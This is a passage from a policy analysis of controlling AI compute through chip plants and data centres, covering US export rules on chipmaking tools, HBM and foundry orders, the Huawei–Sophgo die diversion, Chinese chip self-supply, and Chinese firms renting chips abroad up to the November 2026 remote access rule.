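| Who must consent | A few companies and states | The operator, and a state with authority over it, at every site |
| Time for a rival to build a substitute | Many years | Often one or two years, or less for a customer who can rent elsewhere |

A government can use a plant control to block sales to specific buyers, such as a single company, but not to separate a buyer's harmful projects from its harmless ones. Sastry and colleagues note that export controls target countries and organisations because governments cannot reliably monitor what people do with exported chips. The controls therefore also block useful research. With a quota on total production, a government cannot even choose who gets the chips, though higher prices may push some buyers out.

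Data centre operators can see more, but not everything. They bill many customers by the chip-hour, so they know roughly how much compute each one uses and can rule out a very large training run by a small customer. Network traffic gives another clue, because a cluster that serves users constantly exchanges data with the internet, while a training cluster usually reads data stored on site. Neither billing records nor network traffic shows what a model is learning, and the chips themselves receive only a long series of very simple instructions.

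Plant controls are also hard to reverse, because a quota lowers the return on new plants. If companies respond by building fewer, lifting the quota may bring no extra chips for several years. Sastry and colleagues discuss a "compute reserve" as an alternative. One or more governments would buy most or all of the leading chips at market price and decide how many to sell or lease. Chipmakers would keep their income and their reason to expand. In one version, the reserve would review the evidence every six months and might fill only half of each order, holding the rest until at least the next review.

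Holding back half of a year's additions would leave the world with 70% of the compute it would otherwise have had (with g = 2.5), and the reserve could release the chips later. But the chips would lose value in storage, and buying them could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, given that Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. The reserve could recover some of the money by leasing its chips for purposes it considered safe, but it would then be running data centres as well as controlling supply, and would have a data centre operator's power over individual users.

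Consent matters most for measures meant to cover the whole world. A few governments and companies can restrict the supply of advanced chips worldwide, because almost all buyers depend on the same suppliers. They would need cooperation in every country with a large data centre to get the same coverage that way. A measure against one customer needs less agreement at a data centre, because the operator can act without asking ASML, TSMC or their governments.

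### Which point suits which aim

If the aim is to deny compute to a rival state, restricting new chips works slowly, and it lowers the rival's share of the world's compute without reducing the amount it already has. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that about a tenth of the world's compute has ended up in China since 2022, including chips China makes itself. (Its separate estimate of what Chinese companies own, excluding smuggled chips, is about 5%.) If a rival with a tenth of the world's compute received no more chips while everyone else's compute grew 2.5 times a year, its share would fall to 4.3% after one year and 1.7% after two. But it would still have its existing chips, though it might not be able to gather them in one place. A tenth of the stock at the end of 2025 was 2 million H100-equivalents, more than the 1.7 million that OpenAI was using for all its work. The rival could also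 rent chips abroad, so denial requires controls on foreign data centres as well.

If the aim is to slow growth everywhere, chip plants are the better place to act, though a mild limit has less effect than it may seem. Suppose governments freeze yearly output at last year's level. With g = 2.5, last year's output was 60% of the present stock, so the stock would still grow by 60% in the next year. At the end of that year, it would be 64% of what it would have been without the freeze.

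If chip production stopped, the leading AI developers might hardly be affected at first, because they could still grow by outbidding other users for existing compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of operating compute at the end of 2025. Taking over all of it would increase their compute five- to nearly sevenfold, which is more than a year's growth at OpenAI's recent pace of about four times a year. Other users would never give up everything, but there are already signs of this competition. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that hourly GPU rental prices had risen about 30% that year and named the two companies as the most likely cause. A production limit meant to restrain the most advanced models would therefore first affect universities, small companies and others who could not match their bids. To prevent that, governments would also have to decide how existing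 compute is shared, which they can do only through the owners and operators of data centres.

Licensing particular training runs also depends on data centres, because they are the only place where someone can see a run begin and stop it. Plants could help by building limits into new chips. Sastry and colleagues describe chips that communicate at full speed only within a pre-authorised group, which would make them hard to combine into a large training cluster. They also describe chips that would slow down or stop working unless a regulator renewed a digital licence stored on them. They call such mechanisms highly speculative and warn that attackers could turn a remote off-switch against its owners. The limits would also apply only to new chips. With g = 2.5 and no retirements, 60% of the stock would have them after one year and 84% after two, so a licensing system that started now would still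 have to rely on data-centre operators.

A government that wants to withdraw one user's access has to go through the service provider, since a chip plant has no connection to that user. The provider must be able to identify the user, though. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how, in June 2026, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person anywhere. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it turned the models off for everyone. Businesses and government bodies in allied countries lost access without warning. The order dealt with access to models rather than to chips, but a data centre operator that does not know its customers would face the same problem.

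Even a precise cut-off removes the user from only one service. Someone who has a copy of a model's weights can run the model elsewhere, and a company can return through a subsidiary that the operator does not recognise. Both become easier when fewer operators check their customers.

### Cutting off and watching

In 2019, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman set out a theory of "weaponized interdependence" that helps explain why a government might want either kind of control. As Akimitsu summarises it, a state with jurisdiction over the central nodes of an economic network can deny its adversaries access to them (the chokepoint effect) or gather information from what passes through them (the panopticon effect).

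One of their main examples is SWIFT, the Belgium-based company that carries payment messages between the world's banks. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist financing. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks to comply with European sanctions. The same hub therefore let governments both trace payments and cut banks off from the network.

In AI the two effects are largely separate. Chip plants fit the chokepoint half of the theory well, because if TSMC and its few counterparts refuse a buyer, that buyer has almost nowhere else to go. But a refusal takes much longer to hurt than cutting a bank off from payment messages, because the bank needs those messages every day and a chip's owner needs the plant only once. The plant is a poor panopticon because its records end when the chips leave.

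A data centre works more like SWIFT. Customers need its service continuously, so a cut-off takes effect immediately, and the operator's records show some of what they do. But the cloud market has no single hub and is much less concentrated than advanced packaging, so a customer turned away by one provider can try another. A government has control comparable to SWIFT's only if it can give the same order to most providers at once. The United States perhaps could, because American companies run so many of the large sites. Its power would then come from its authority over many companies rather than from any one facility.

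Cutting off customers can also conflict with gathering information about them. Once an operator cuts off a customer, it no longer sees what that customer computes, and the customer may move to a provider that keeps no useful records. So a government that relies on data centres for information has a reason to leave some suspicious customers connected. The conflict is smaller at chip plants, because there is less information to lose.

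### Whether control wears out with use

Each use of a chokepoint gives the buyers it cuts off a reason to develop alternatives. After a cut-off, buyers have to consider whether the supply will last as well as which chip is best, so a slower domestic chip may look like the safer purchase. Those purchases give the domestic maker money and experience, while the foreign supplier loses revenue that could have paid for its next product. Sastry and colleagues list both effects among the drawbacks of export controls. China, which already makes some of its own AI chips, is the main test case.

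Akimitsu gives this argument some indirect support. For every mineral in the study with reported reserves, the reserves are less concentrated than the refining. Countries therefore became dominant mostly by building capacity, which others could do too. But refining a metal is far easier to copy than making an advanced chip, so this shows only that concentration can change, not how soon.

Allies, like rivals, may react to these controls. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude from the June 2026 case that access to the best American models can disappear within days, whatever a country's alliances. They advise smaller states to negotiate guarantees of access, run models on infrastructure they control, keep open-weight models as a fallback and pool capacity with their neighbours. They do not expect more than a handful of states to train leading models, because the cost multiplies by two to three and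 a half each year. A country that followed this advice would depend less on foreign operators but would still have to buy foreign chips, so control through data centres may weaken sooner than control through chip plants.

One reply is that some parts of the supply chain are too hard to replace soon enough to matter for policy. EUV machines took decades to develop, and a rival would need many other tools as well. Sastry and colleagues mention the counter-argument that older methods could produce high-end chips, though significantly less efficiently. A rival with enough money and electricity might accept that loss.

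Another reply is that a substitute has to catch up with growing world output. Suppose a state needs five years to build an industry that matches today's world output of AI compute. If world output grows 2.5-fold a year, that industry will provide only about 1% of the total when it is ready. If growth slows to 1.5-fold a year, it will provide 13%. Epoch AI doubts that the present pace can last unless the whole economy grows dramatically faster, since AI investment already equals about 3% of US GDP. Slower growth would also weaken the plant control. At 1.5-fold growth, a one-year stop would leave the world with 67% of the compute it would have had, compared with 40% at the present rate.

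Even without controls, a rival might have built its own industry for reasons of security or national pride. In that case the controls are responsible only for speeding this up, and the effect is hard to measure because nobody can observe the same country without them. The objection is strongest where a government uses the chokepoint for commercial or diplomatic gains too small to justify giving others a reason to stop relying on it. Sastry and colleagues recommend reserving compute controls for risks that justify acting in advance, and periodically reviewing which technologies they cover.

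## Restricting who can have advanced chips made

A government can restrict a rival's chip supply at the manufacturing stage by denying the rival's own plants the machines, materials and memory they need, and by forbidding foundries elsewhere to make advanced chips for the rival's designers. The United States has done both to China since October 2022. Each measure depends on the other, because a Chinese designer that TSMC turns away will go to SMIC, China's largest foundry, and one that SMIC cannot serve will try to regain access to TSMC.

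### Tools, materials and memory

The controls of 7 October 2022 required a licence to supply equipment to Chinese plants that made logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or finer, or comparably advanced memory. They also barred Americans from helping such plants without a licence. Names such as "16 nanometres" refer to generations of manufacturing process and no longer measure any one part of a chip. The 16/14 generation is a convenient legal boundary because its transistors stand up from the silicon as fins, a structure BIS calls non-planar.

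Lithography machines are an example of how BIS writes such a control. The finest feature a machine can print equals the wavelength of its light times a factor K, divided by the numerical aperture of its lens. Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens takes in. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets K at 0.25. The formula then gives about 10 nanometres for an EUV machine, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and an aperture of 0.33. It gives about 36 nanometres for the best older machines, which shine 193-nanometre light through water and have an aperture of 1.35.

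ASML has not been allowed to sell EUV machines to China, so SMIC makes its 7-nanometre chips on older machines. SMIC prints a single layer in several exposures, each slightly offset from the last, and the exposures must line up almost perfectly. BIS therefore also looks at overlay, the error in aligning one pattern with another. Machines that can print features of 45 nanometres or smaller fall under the main control if their overlay is 1.5 nanometres or less. A second entry covers those with an overlay between 1.5 and 2.4 nanometres. Other entries cover add-ons that raise a machine's output by more than 1%, software for designing chips around multiple exposures, and EUV supplies such as mask blanks and the thin films that keep dust off the masks.

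In December 2024 BIS extended these controls with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) and a companion rule. The companion rule added 140 companies and other bodies to the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties that need a licence to receive US goods (Friedman and O'Casey, *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2024). For 16 of them, the licence requirement also covered certain tools made abroad with US technology. A month later BIS extended this requirement for foreign-made tools to any plant in the countries of concern that makes advanced logic or memory, listed or not, if the supplier knows the tool is going there.

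The same package also controls exports of HBM with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of area. A stack of HBM3, a generation that went on sale in 2022, moves about 819 gigabytes per second and covers about 120 square millimetres, or nearly 7 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. Samsung and SK Hynix therefore need a licence to sell such stacks to China, though the control excludes memory already packaged with a processor.

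China can respond by making its own HBM, so BIS also restricts tools for plants that make advanced DRAM, the memory that goes into the stacks. In December 2024 it defined advanced DRAM using cell size and density figures from an industry roadmap, but then found that the corresponding chips on the market were less dense than the roadmap said. In January 2025 it lowered the density limit from 0.288 to 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, which brought in any Chinese plant making DRAM at, say, 0.25.

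These measures limit how fast a Chinese plant can expand and which process it can move to next, but they don't remove the machines it already has. Like chips, installed machines keep working, though they need parts and servicing. A plant that expects a ban can also stock up before it takes effect.

### How TSMC came to make dies for Huawei

Since 2020, when BIS applied a foreign direct product rule to Huawei, the company has not been able to order advanced chips openly from TSMC. In October 2024 the analysis firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B, an AI chip, and found a die that TSMC had made. The die matched a design TSMC had produced for Sophgo, a Chinese designer linked to Bitmain, which makes bitcoin-mining machines. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and informed the US government. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

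Lennart Heim estimated in 2025 that TSMC had made almost three million dies of the matching design. All of them were ordered through a single customer account. Huawei's later Ascend 910C joins two such dies in one package and has about 80% of an H100's computing performance. If every die had worked and Huawei had found enough memory, the dies would have supplied about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, or about 6% of all the AI compute sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

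TSMC was supposed to notice such orders, because BIS had told foundries since October 2023 to be suspicious of any chip with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. BIS later listed the weaknesses of this warning. A chip with fewer than 50 billion transistors could exceed the performance limit. A customer could order a die just below the number and have another company package it into something more powerful. Even a foundry that did its own packaging might have a contract that kept it from examining the design file, and the file doesn't readily show how fast a chip will run.

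Sophgo's order was close to the worst case for this system because the foundry had to rely on the customer's account of what the die was for. BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025, as one of 16 additions. But a listing only stops a known company, and a buyer can set up another one.

### The foundry rule of January 2025

BIS therefore reversed the burden of proof. From 31 January 2025, a foundry or packaging company had to presume that any logic chip at 16/14 nanometres or finer was an advanced AI chip for data centres, and so needed a licence, unless someone BIS trusted showed otherwise. Lawyers call this the foundry due diligence rule. Manufacturers can check its criteria themselves, because the foundry knows which process it used and can work out the number of transistors with the packager.

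The presumption places the chip in export category 3A090.a, which depends mainly on total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second has a TPP of 4,800, the threshold for this category. Chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 also qualify if their performance density (TPP divided by die area) is high enough. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

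A foundry could overcome the presumption in three ways. The first was a data sheet from a designer with special status, showing that the chip was below the limits. The other two used a count of the transistors in the finished package. The foundry could supply the count itself if it packaged the chip outside China and other arms-embargoed countries, or a packaging company on an approved list could supply it. A count below 30 billion was enough, with or without HBM. For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029 (the text gives no figure for 2028).

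The first lists named 33 approved designers and 24 approved packaging companies. The designers included Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China cannot join either list. BIS reasoned that these companies could come under heavy pressure to give foundries false information.

A designer that BIS had not yet vetted could be "authorised" instead, if it had no Chinese parent and its headquarters were in Taiwan or in one of two groups of mostly allied countries (A:1 and A:5). The designer had to give the foundry information about its ownership and products, which the foundry passed to BIS every quarter. The foundry also had to fill in a questionnaire on warning signs, such as a freight company named as the final destination or a customer that seemed to be overpaying.

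BIS expected only 375 more licence applications a year, because most foundry customers would qualify for an exemption. But much of the checking fell to companies that earn money from the orders. Tom's Hardware reported in *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* that a House member wanted the government to enforce the rule so that chipmakers would vet their customers adequately.

### The November 2026 rule, step by step

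The transistor count left a legal route open to Chinese designers. A Chinese company could not be approved or authorised, but it could still have TSMC make a chip at 7 nanometres if TSMC or an approved packager attested that the finished package was small enough. BIS closed this route with BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, whose other half restricts the renting of compute. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out the foundry changes. Combined with what remains of the 2025 rule, they give a foundry the following procedure:

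1. Check the process. A planar logic chip on an older process than 16/14 nanometres does not trigger the presumption. For anything finer, presume a controlled data centre chip.
2. Check the designer's status. If the designer is approved or authorised, its data sheet decides whether the chip is above or below the performance limits.
3. If the designer has neither status, check where it is and where its ultimate parent has its headquarters. If either is in country groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, or in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, the presumption generally stands, whatever the chip's size.
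4. For other designers, count the transistors in the finished package and check for HBM. The foundry or an approved packager can still attest that the chip is small enough.
5. If the chip falls in category 3A090.a and its designer is neither approved nor authorised, obtain a licence, regardless of where the chip is going.

Group D:5 consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The other two D groups cover countries that raise security or missile concerns for the United States. The third step treats ownership separately from location, so a designer whose parent company is in Shanghai cannot avoid the restrictions by having an office in Munich.

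Earlier controls depended mainly on where a chip was going and who would receive it. Under the fifth step, a chip shipped from Taiwan to a buyer in France can need a licence because of who designed it.

Authorised status will also soon be harder to keep. From April 2026, designers were going to need to apply for full approval to keep it, but BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December 2026. After that, a designer keeps the status for 180 days from its application, so one that applies on 31 December has until 29 June 2027. If BIS has not approved it by then, it can no longer clear chips with its own data sheet. BIS expected about 20 more designers to be approved because of the extra time.

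### A phone chip and an AI chip

Xiaomi's XRING O1, a phone processor that TSMC makes at 3 nanometres, has about 19 billion transistors on a 109-square-millimetre die and no high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Suppose a second designer, based in Singapore with a parent company in Shenzhen, wants an AI chip with HBM and two 7-nanometre dies of 25 billion transistors each.

| Rule | Xiaomi's phone chip | Two-die AI chip |
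|---|---|---|
| October 2023 warning | No concern | No concern if the foundry sees only one die of 25 billion |
| January 2025 presumption | Cleared if TSMC or an approved packager attests to fewer than 30 billion transistors | Stands, because the package has 50 billion |
| November 2026 presumption | Stands, because Xiaomi's headquarters are in Beijing | Stands, because the parent is in Shenzhen |
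| Likely result now | A licence after a delay | No chip, unless BIS grants a licence |

The 2025 rule treated both chips sensibly. It allowed the phone chip but restricted an AI chip split into two modest dies to evade the controls. Under the November change, the two-die chip remains restricted, but the phone chip is now restricted too.

BIS gains control over smaller AI chips. If the Singapore designer had used only one of its dies, with HBM, the package would have had 25 billion transistors and passed the count. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so a chip with the same performance per transistor would reach the TPP limit of 4,800 with about 24 billion. A 7-nanometre design would probably perform worse per transistor, and in 2025 BIS thought it very unlikely that a package below the transistor limit could be an advanced AI chip. However, the margin was thin, and a buyer can connect many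 small chips into a cluster.

This extra safety burdens the makers of Chinese phone chips, because they can no longer prove that a chip is harmless. They must instead get a licence, which BIS can refuse, delay or attach conditions to.

### Effects by early December

Within days, TSMC ordered a halt to affected work at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer obtained a US licence, according to *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times based on two people familiar with the matter. Affected Chinese designers are generally limited to 28- and 40-nanometre processes, and may not use HBM or advanced packaging even with those. TSMC told its staff to check customers' locations, parents, major shareholders, packagers and shipping routes, including for orders through subsidiaries in allied countries. One source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers had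 still been using TSMC's 7-nanometre process until 19 November.

Samsung has also suspended some deliveries, according to a Financial Times report cited in Asianet Newsable's *TSMC, Samsung Reportedly Suspend Some Chip Deliveries To Chinese Customers*. Samsung's Chinese customers include Kunlun, Baidu's AI chip unit, and ByteDance, though the report does not show that either lost shipments. TSMC makes phone processors for Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo. An industry insider expected Washington to grant licences for phone chips, but only after delays that could disrupt production.

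Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* cited a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC had also paused some work for designers outside China while it checked their compliance. A source told Nikkei that the pause affected chips for phones and self-driving cars and that start-ups in several Asian countries would suffer. The Vanguard USA (2026) noted that TSMC had not confirmed the pause and that nobody had said how many shipments it involved.

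Some of the alarm may come from a misreading. Tom's Hardware presented the presumption at 16/14 nanometres as new and as applying to everyone's chips, but it dates from January 2025. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the routes BIS has narrowed depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent is. The legal text is also confusing, because one paragraph of the 2025 version, read literally, applies the presumption to packages with fewer than 30 billion transistors, whereas the preamble applies it to packages above that limit. Only the preamble's version makes sense, since a chip is cleared by having fewer than 30 billion.

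Designers in Israel have a more lasting problem because Israel is outside the groups whose companies can be authorised. Those that design advanced AI chips need full approval or a licence for each transaction. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) predicts immediate disruption for those without approval. The same applies to a designer in Singapore or Malaysia with no Chinese owner. These companies did nothing to cause the Sophgo case, but a foundry cannot quickly distinguish them from shell companies.

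South Korea could lose business now that BIS has cut back the approved-packager route. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) described the route as a fast track for orders from designers in third countries, and reported concern for Samsung's foundry and for Korean packaging companies. Six Korean companies, including Samsung, were on the first packaging list. They are still approved, but BIS no longer accepts their assurances for many customers.

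### What China can make for itself

Designers that TSMC and Samsung turn away can use few manufacturers besides SMIC. SMIC's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was about $3 billion, mostly from older processes. Outside analysts estimated in 2025 that it could make tens of thousands of 7-nanometre wafers a month.

The number of working chips also depends on yield, the share of dies that work. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that the yield on Huawei's AI chips had risen to nearly 40%, from about 20% a year earlier. A wafer holds about 80 large AI dies of about 650 square millimetres each, so a 40% yield gives 32 good dies. At Huawei's target of 60%, it would give 48.

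Estimates of Huawei's output differ widely. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to produce up to 1.6 million dies for its Ascend line in 2026. That is enough for 800,000 chips with two dies each, or roughly 650,000 H100-equivalents. If world sales kept growing at the recent rate, they would reach about 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Huawei's plan would be 2% of that, in line with Epoch AI's low forecast for the company.

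At 32 good dies per wafer, making 1.6 million dies a year takes 50,000 wafers, or about 4,200 a month. SMIC's 7-nanometre lines should be able to supply that, even though they also make Huawei's phone chips. Wafer capacity therefore does not look like the tightest limit on Huawei's plan, unless yields are much worse than reported.

Memory supply looks tighter. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei had obtained about 13 million HBM stacks, mostly from Samsung and before the ban took full effect. An Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so that was enough for about 1.6 million chips. SemiAnalysis expected CXMT, China's main DRAM maker, to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 chips. Huawei's planned 800,000 chips would need 6.4 million stacks, leaving 4.4 million to come from the stockpile. At that rate the full stockpile would last about three years, and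 Huawei had already used part of it. Huawei has announced its own HBM for newer chips, which would ease the shortage if it can make enough.

The November rule may also worsen the shortage of wafers. If BIS is slow to license phone chips, Chinese phone makers will compete with Huawei's AI business for production lines at SMIC, which the Financial Times report already described as short of capacity. About 580 dies the size of Xiaomi's phone chip fit on a wafer, so making ten million takes at least 17,000 wafers. SMIC would need more, because each die would be larger on its coarser process. At a 40% yield, 17,000 wafers could instead produce about 270,000 two-die AI chips.

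Nvidia has lost most of the large Chinese market for AI chips. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said in October 2025 that its share had fallen from 95% to zero. The Chinese government had contributed to this by discouraging purchases of the weaker chips that the US still allowed. Since January 2026, BIS has considered sales to China of chips up to the H200 case by case, on conditions that include a promise not to take foundry capacity from chips for American users (BIS 2026).

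### Did the controls speed up Chinese self-supply?

Critics say the controls gave China's chip industry customers it could not have won by itself. Before 2022, Chinese internet companies had little reason to buy slower domestic chips with poor software when they could buy Nvidia's, but the threat of a cut-off gave them one. Nvidia's lost sales are the best evidence for this view. Huawei's yields also doubled in a year, which fits this view because engineers learn to raise yields mostly by running wafers.

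Defenders reply that Chinese output would be far larger without the controls. SMIC could have bought EUV machines, Huawei could have ordered from TSMC, and both could have bought as much HBM as Samsung would sell. BIS says its 2022 rule significantly reduced China's ability to produce advanced chips on its own, though the agency is judging its own policy. The Sophgo case offers more independent evidence. Through one disguised account, Huawei obtained nearly three million dies from TSMC, about seven times the roughly 400,000 dies from domestic plants in 2025 implied by Kessler's estimate of 200,000 chips. The comparison is rough because the TSMC dies came over more than one year.

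Critics and defenders of the controls often measure different things. Suppose that without controls Chinese companies would buy a million foreign AI chips and 100,000 domestic ones, and that with controls they would get 200,000 foreign and 300,000 domestic. With controls, domestic output is three times as high and its market share is 60% instead of 9%, but China has fewer than half as many chips in total. Critics can correctly cite the higher domestic output and market share, while defenders can correctly cite the smaller total.

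The label "domestic" can also be misleading. TSMC made some Chinese alternatives to Nvidia's chips on its 7-nanometre lines until November 2026, so their sales were evidence of progress in Chinese chip design but not manufacturing. An estimate of self-supply should count only chips whose dies and memory both come from Chinese plants. This also excludes Huawei chips that use stockpiled Samsung memory.

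Timing weakens the critics' case somewhat. China set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and made semiconductors a priority of its industrial plan in 2015, years before the 2022 controls. Some of the growth since 2022 would have happened without the controls. But Chinese companies had been able to buy better foreign chips despite the government's wishes, and the controls took that choice away from many of them.

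The best evidence for distinguishing between the two explanations is what limits production. If Chinese plants had idle capacity and lacked customers, controls that sent them customers would have raised output. If they already had more orders than they could fill, extra customers would mostly lengthen queues and raise prices. The reported shortages at SMIC and in HBM suggest that orders have exceeded capacity, at least since 2025. For the next few years, then, the controls on tools and memory and the ban on foundry orders will probably reduce Chinese output by more than the additional demand raises it.

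The November rule provides a new test, because it sends more designers to SMIC without giving SMIC any new tools. If SMIC's advanced output in 2027 grows no faster than it had already planned, supply was the limit, while a jump in output would strengthen the critics' case considerably. Comparing types of equipment would also help. Chinese toolmakers should be gaining ground fastest in the categories BIS restricts if the controls are the cause, and about equally in all categories if the cause is Beijing's own industrial policy.

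The answer could change in the 2030s, when money spent now on chipmaking tools may pay off. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine that generated EUV light but had not yet produced a working chip. The Chinese government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Even then, SMIC would need many such machines and years of practice with them to match what TSMC can already do.

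## Restricting where finished chips go and who can rent them

US limits on chip exports kept Chinese companies from buying the best AI chips, but until November 2026 those companies could generally rent the same chips in other countries. Export law covers goods, software and technology that change hands, but a company in Beijing that runs its work in a Malaysian data centre receives only the results. BIS had advised that such rentals fell outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

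### How renting replaced buying

The October 2022 controls covered finished chips as well as chipmaking tools. At first a chip needed a licence for China only if it was fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the arithmetic speed of the A100 and H100 but had slower links. In October 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the test of link speed and relied on total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, which ruled out the H800 too. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had only about 15% of the H100's TPP, but its memory was faster, which made it useful for inference.

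The 2023 revision also required a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going, so ByteDance could not buy H100s for its own site in Singapore without one. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this requirement was still in force, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). But the revision did not settle whether a chip in somebody else's data centre was also "for" the Chinese company that rented it, and many companies assumed that it was not.

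| Since | What a Chinese company could buy for use in China | What it could rent abroad |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | A800 and H800, with slower links | Any chip |
| October 2023 | H20 and weaker chips | Any chip, as many companies read the rules |
| January 2026 | Up to the H200, with a licence | Any chip, on the same reading |
| November 2026 | Up to the H200, with a licence | Any chip, but above 12 million TPP the supplier or operator needs a licence |

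As demand for chips fell in China, it rose in nearby countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review. In January 2025, in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the analyst Dylan Patel described ByteDance as a top customer of Oracle and Google. He said Malaysia had been adding about 3 GW of data centre capacity over a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024.

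Companies used the rented chips for training as well as for serving users. Jacobs's *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore* cites Financial Times sources who said that both companies ran parts of their large training runs in South-East Asia. The move offshore accelerated after April 2025, when the United States tightened controls on the H20. DeepSeek was an exception because it had bought a large stock of Nvidia chips before the bans. Tencent made a rental deal in Japan, according to the Carnegie Endowment, so renting abroad was not confined to countries with weak export controls.

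### Country caps, approved operators and the H200

The Biden administration tried to close the gap in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies kept almost unrestricted access to chips, and countries under a US arms embargo got almost none. Each remaining country could import chips with a combined TPP of 790 million between 2025 and 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025). A government that aligned its chip controls with Washington's could get its cap raised by up to 100%. The campus near Johor Bahru alone now has nearly six times the compute that a doubled cap would have allowed Malaysia.

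Cloud companies from the United States and its closest allies could build outside the caps if BIS approved them, provided they met security conditions and kept no more than 7% of their AI compute in any one capped country. Washington would thus have controlled both how many chips reached a country and which operators could run more. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of certain advanced models, with a threshold of 10^26 training operations.

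Most of the requirements were due to start on 15 May 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. BIS announced that month that it would not enforce them, after protests from industry and allied governments. The caps never took effect, so there is no evidence of how well they would have worked. Nothing replaced them for the next 18 months, and Chinese companies kept renting chips.

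In January 2026 the Trump administration loosened the controls on direct sales. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and comparable or weaker chips. The exporter must show that the sale takes no production capacity from American customers and have an independent laboratory in the United States test at least a sample from each batch. The Chinese buyer must also screen the people who use the chips remotely.

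A seller may ship at most half as many units of a chip to China and Macau as it ships to customers in the United States, according to the law firm Pillsbury. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, argued in the agency's *News and Updates* (2026) that such sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

Chinese companies still had a reason to rent chips under the new policy. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, while a B200, which the policy does not cover, has about 36,000. A Chinese company could therefore rent a chip more than twice as fast as the best one it could hope to buy.

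### How much of China's compute is abroad

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that China can use about 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026, about 1 million of them (22%) remotely. It expected the total to reach 8.8 million by the end of 2027, with 2.8 million (32%) used remotely, according to ServerNews, a Russian technology site that cites the South China Morning Post. Rented chips would supply 43% of the increase. The institute was calling for tighter limits on cloud access when it published the forecast, which shows what Chinese companies might have rented without those limits.

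ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* also estimates about a fifth for November 2026. It puts the share for training the most advanced models higher, at about a third, because rented chips are in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. That third is roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, about what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk also cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which suggests that six leading models from four Chinese developers show signs that their developers used Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. Those developers could only have rented or smuggled them.

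Agreement on a fifth is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk's April estimate was more than a third and changed when ChinaTalk built a new model. The underlying numbers are poor. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tried to count every chip China obtained by any route, while a companion article worked backwards from what Chinese models need. Cloud providers could settle much of the question, but they do not publish how much Chinese customers rent, and *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* reports no known case of a provider giving the figure to the US government.

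The known sites are few, which should help enforcement. ChinaTalk calculates from Epoch AI's data that three sites in Johor hold about 94% of the tracked overseas compute with likely Chinese tenants. Two belong to DayOne, including the Nusajaya campus, and one to Bridge Data Centres. Most of the rest is at an Oracle site on the Indonesian island of Batam. The data leave out any compute Epoch AI has not found, and small rented clusters in ordinary data centres are hard to see from a satellite.

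### Section 744.24, step by step

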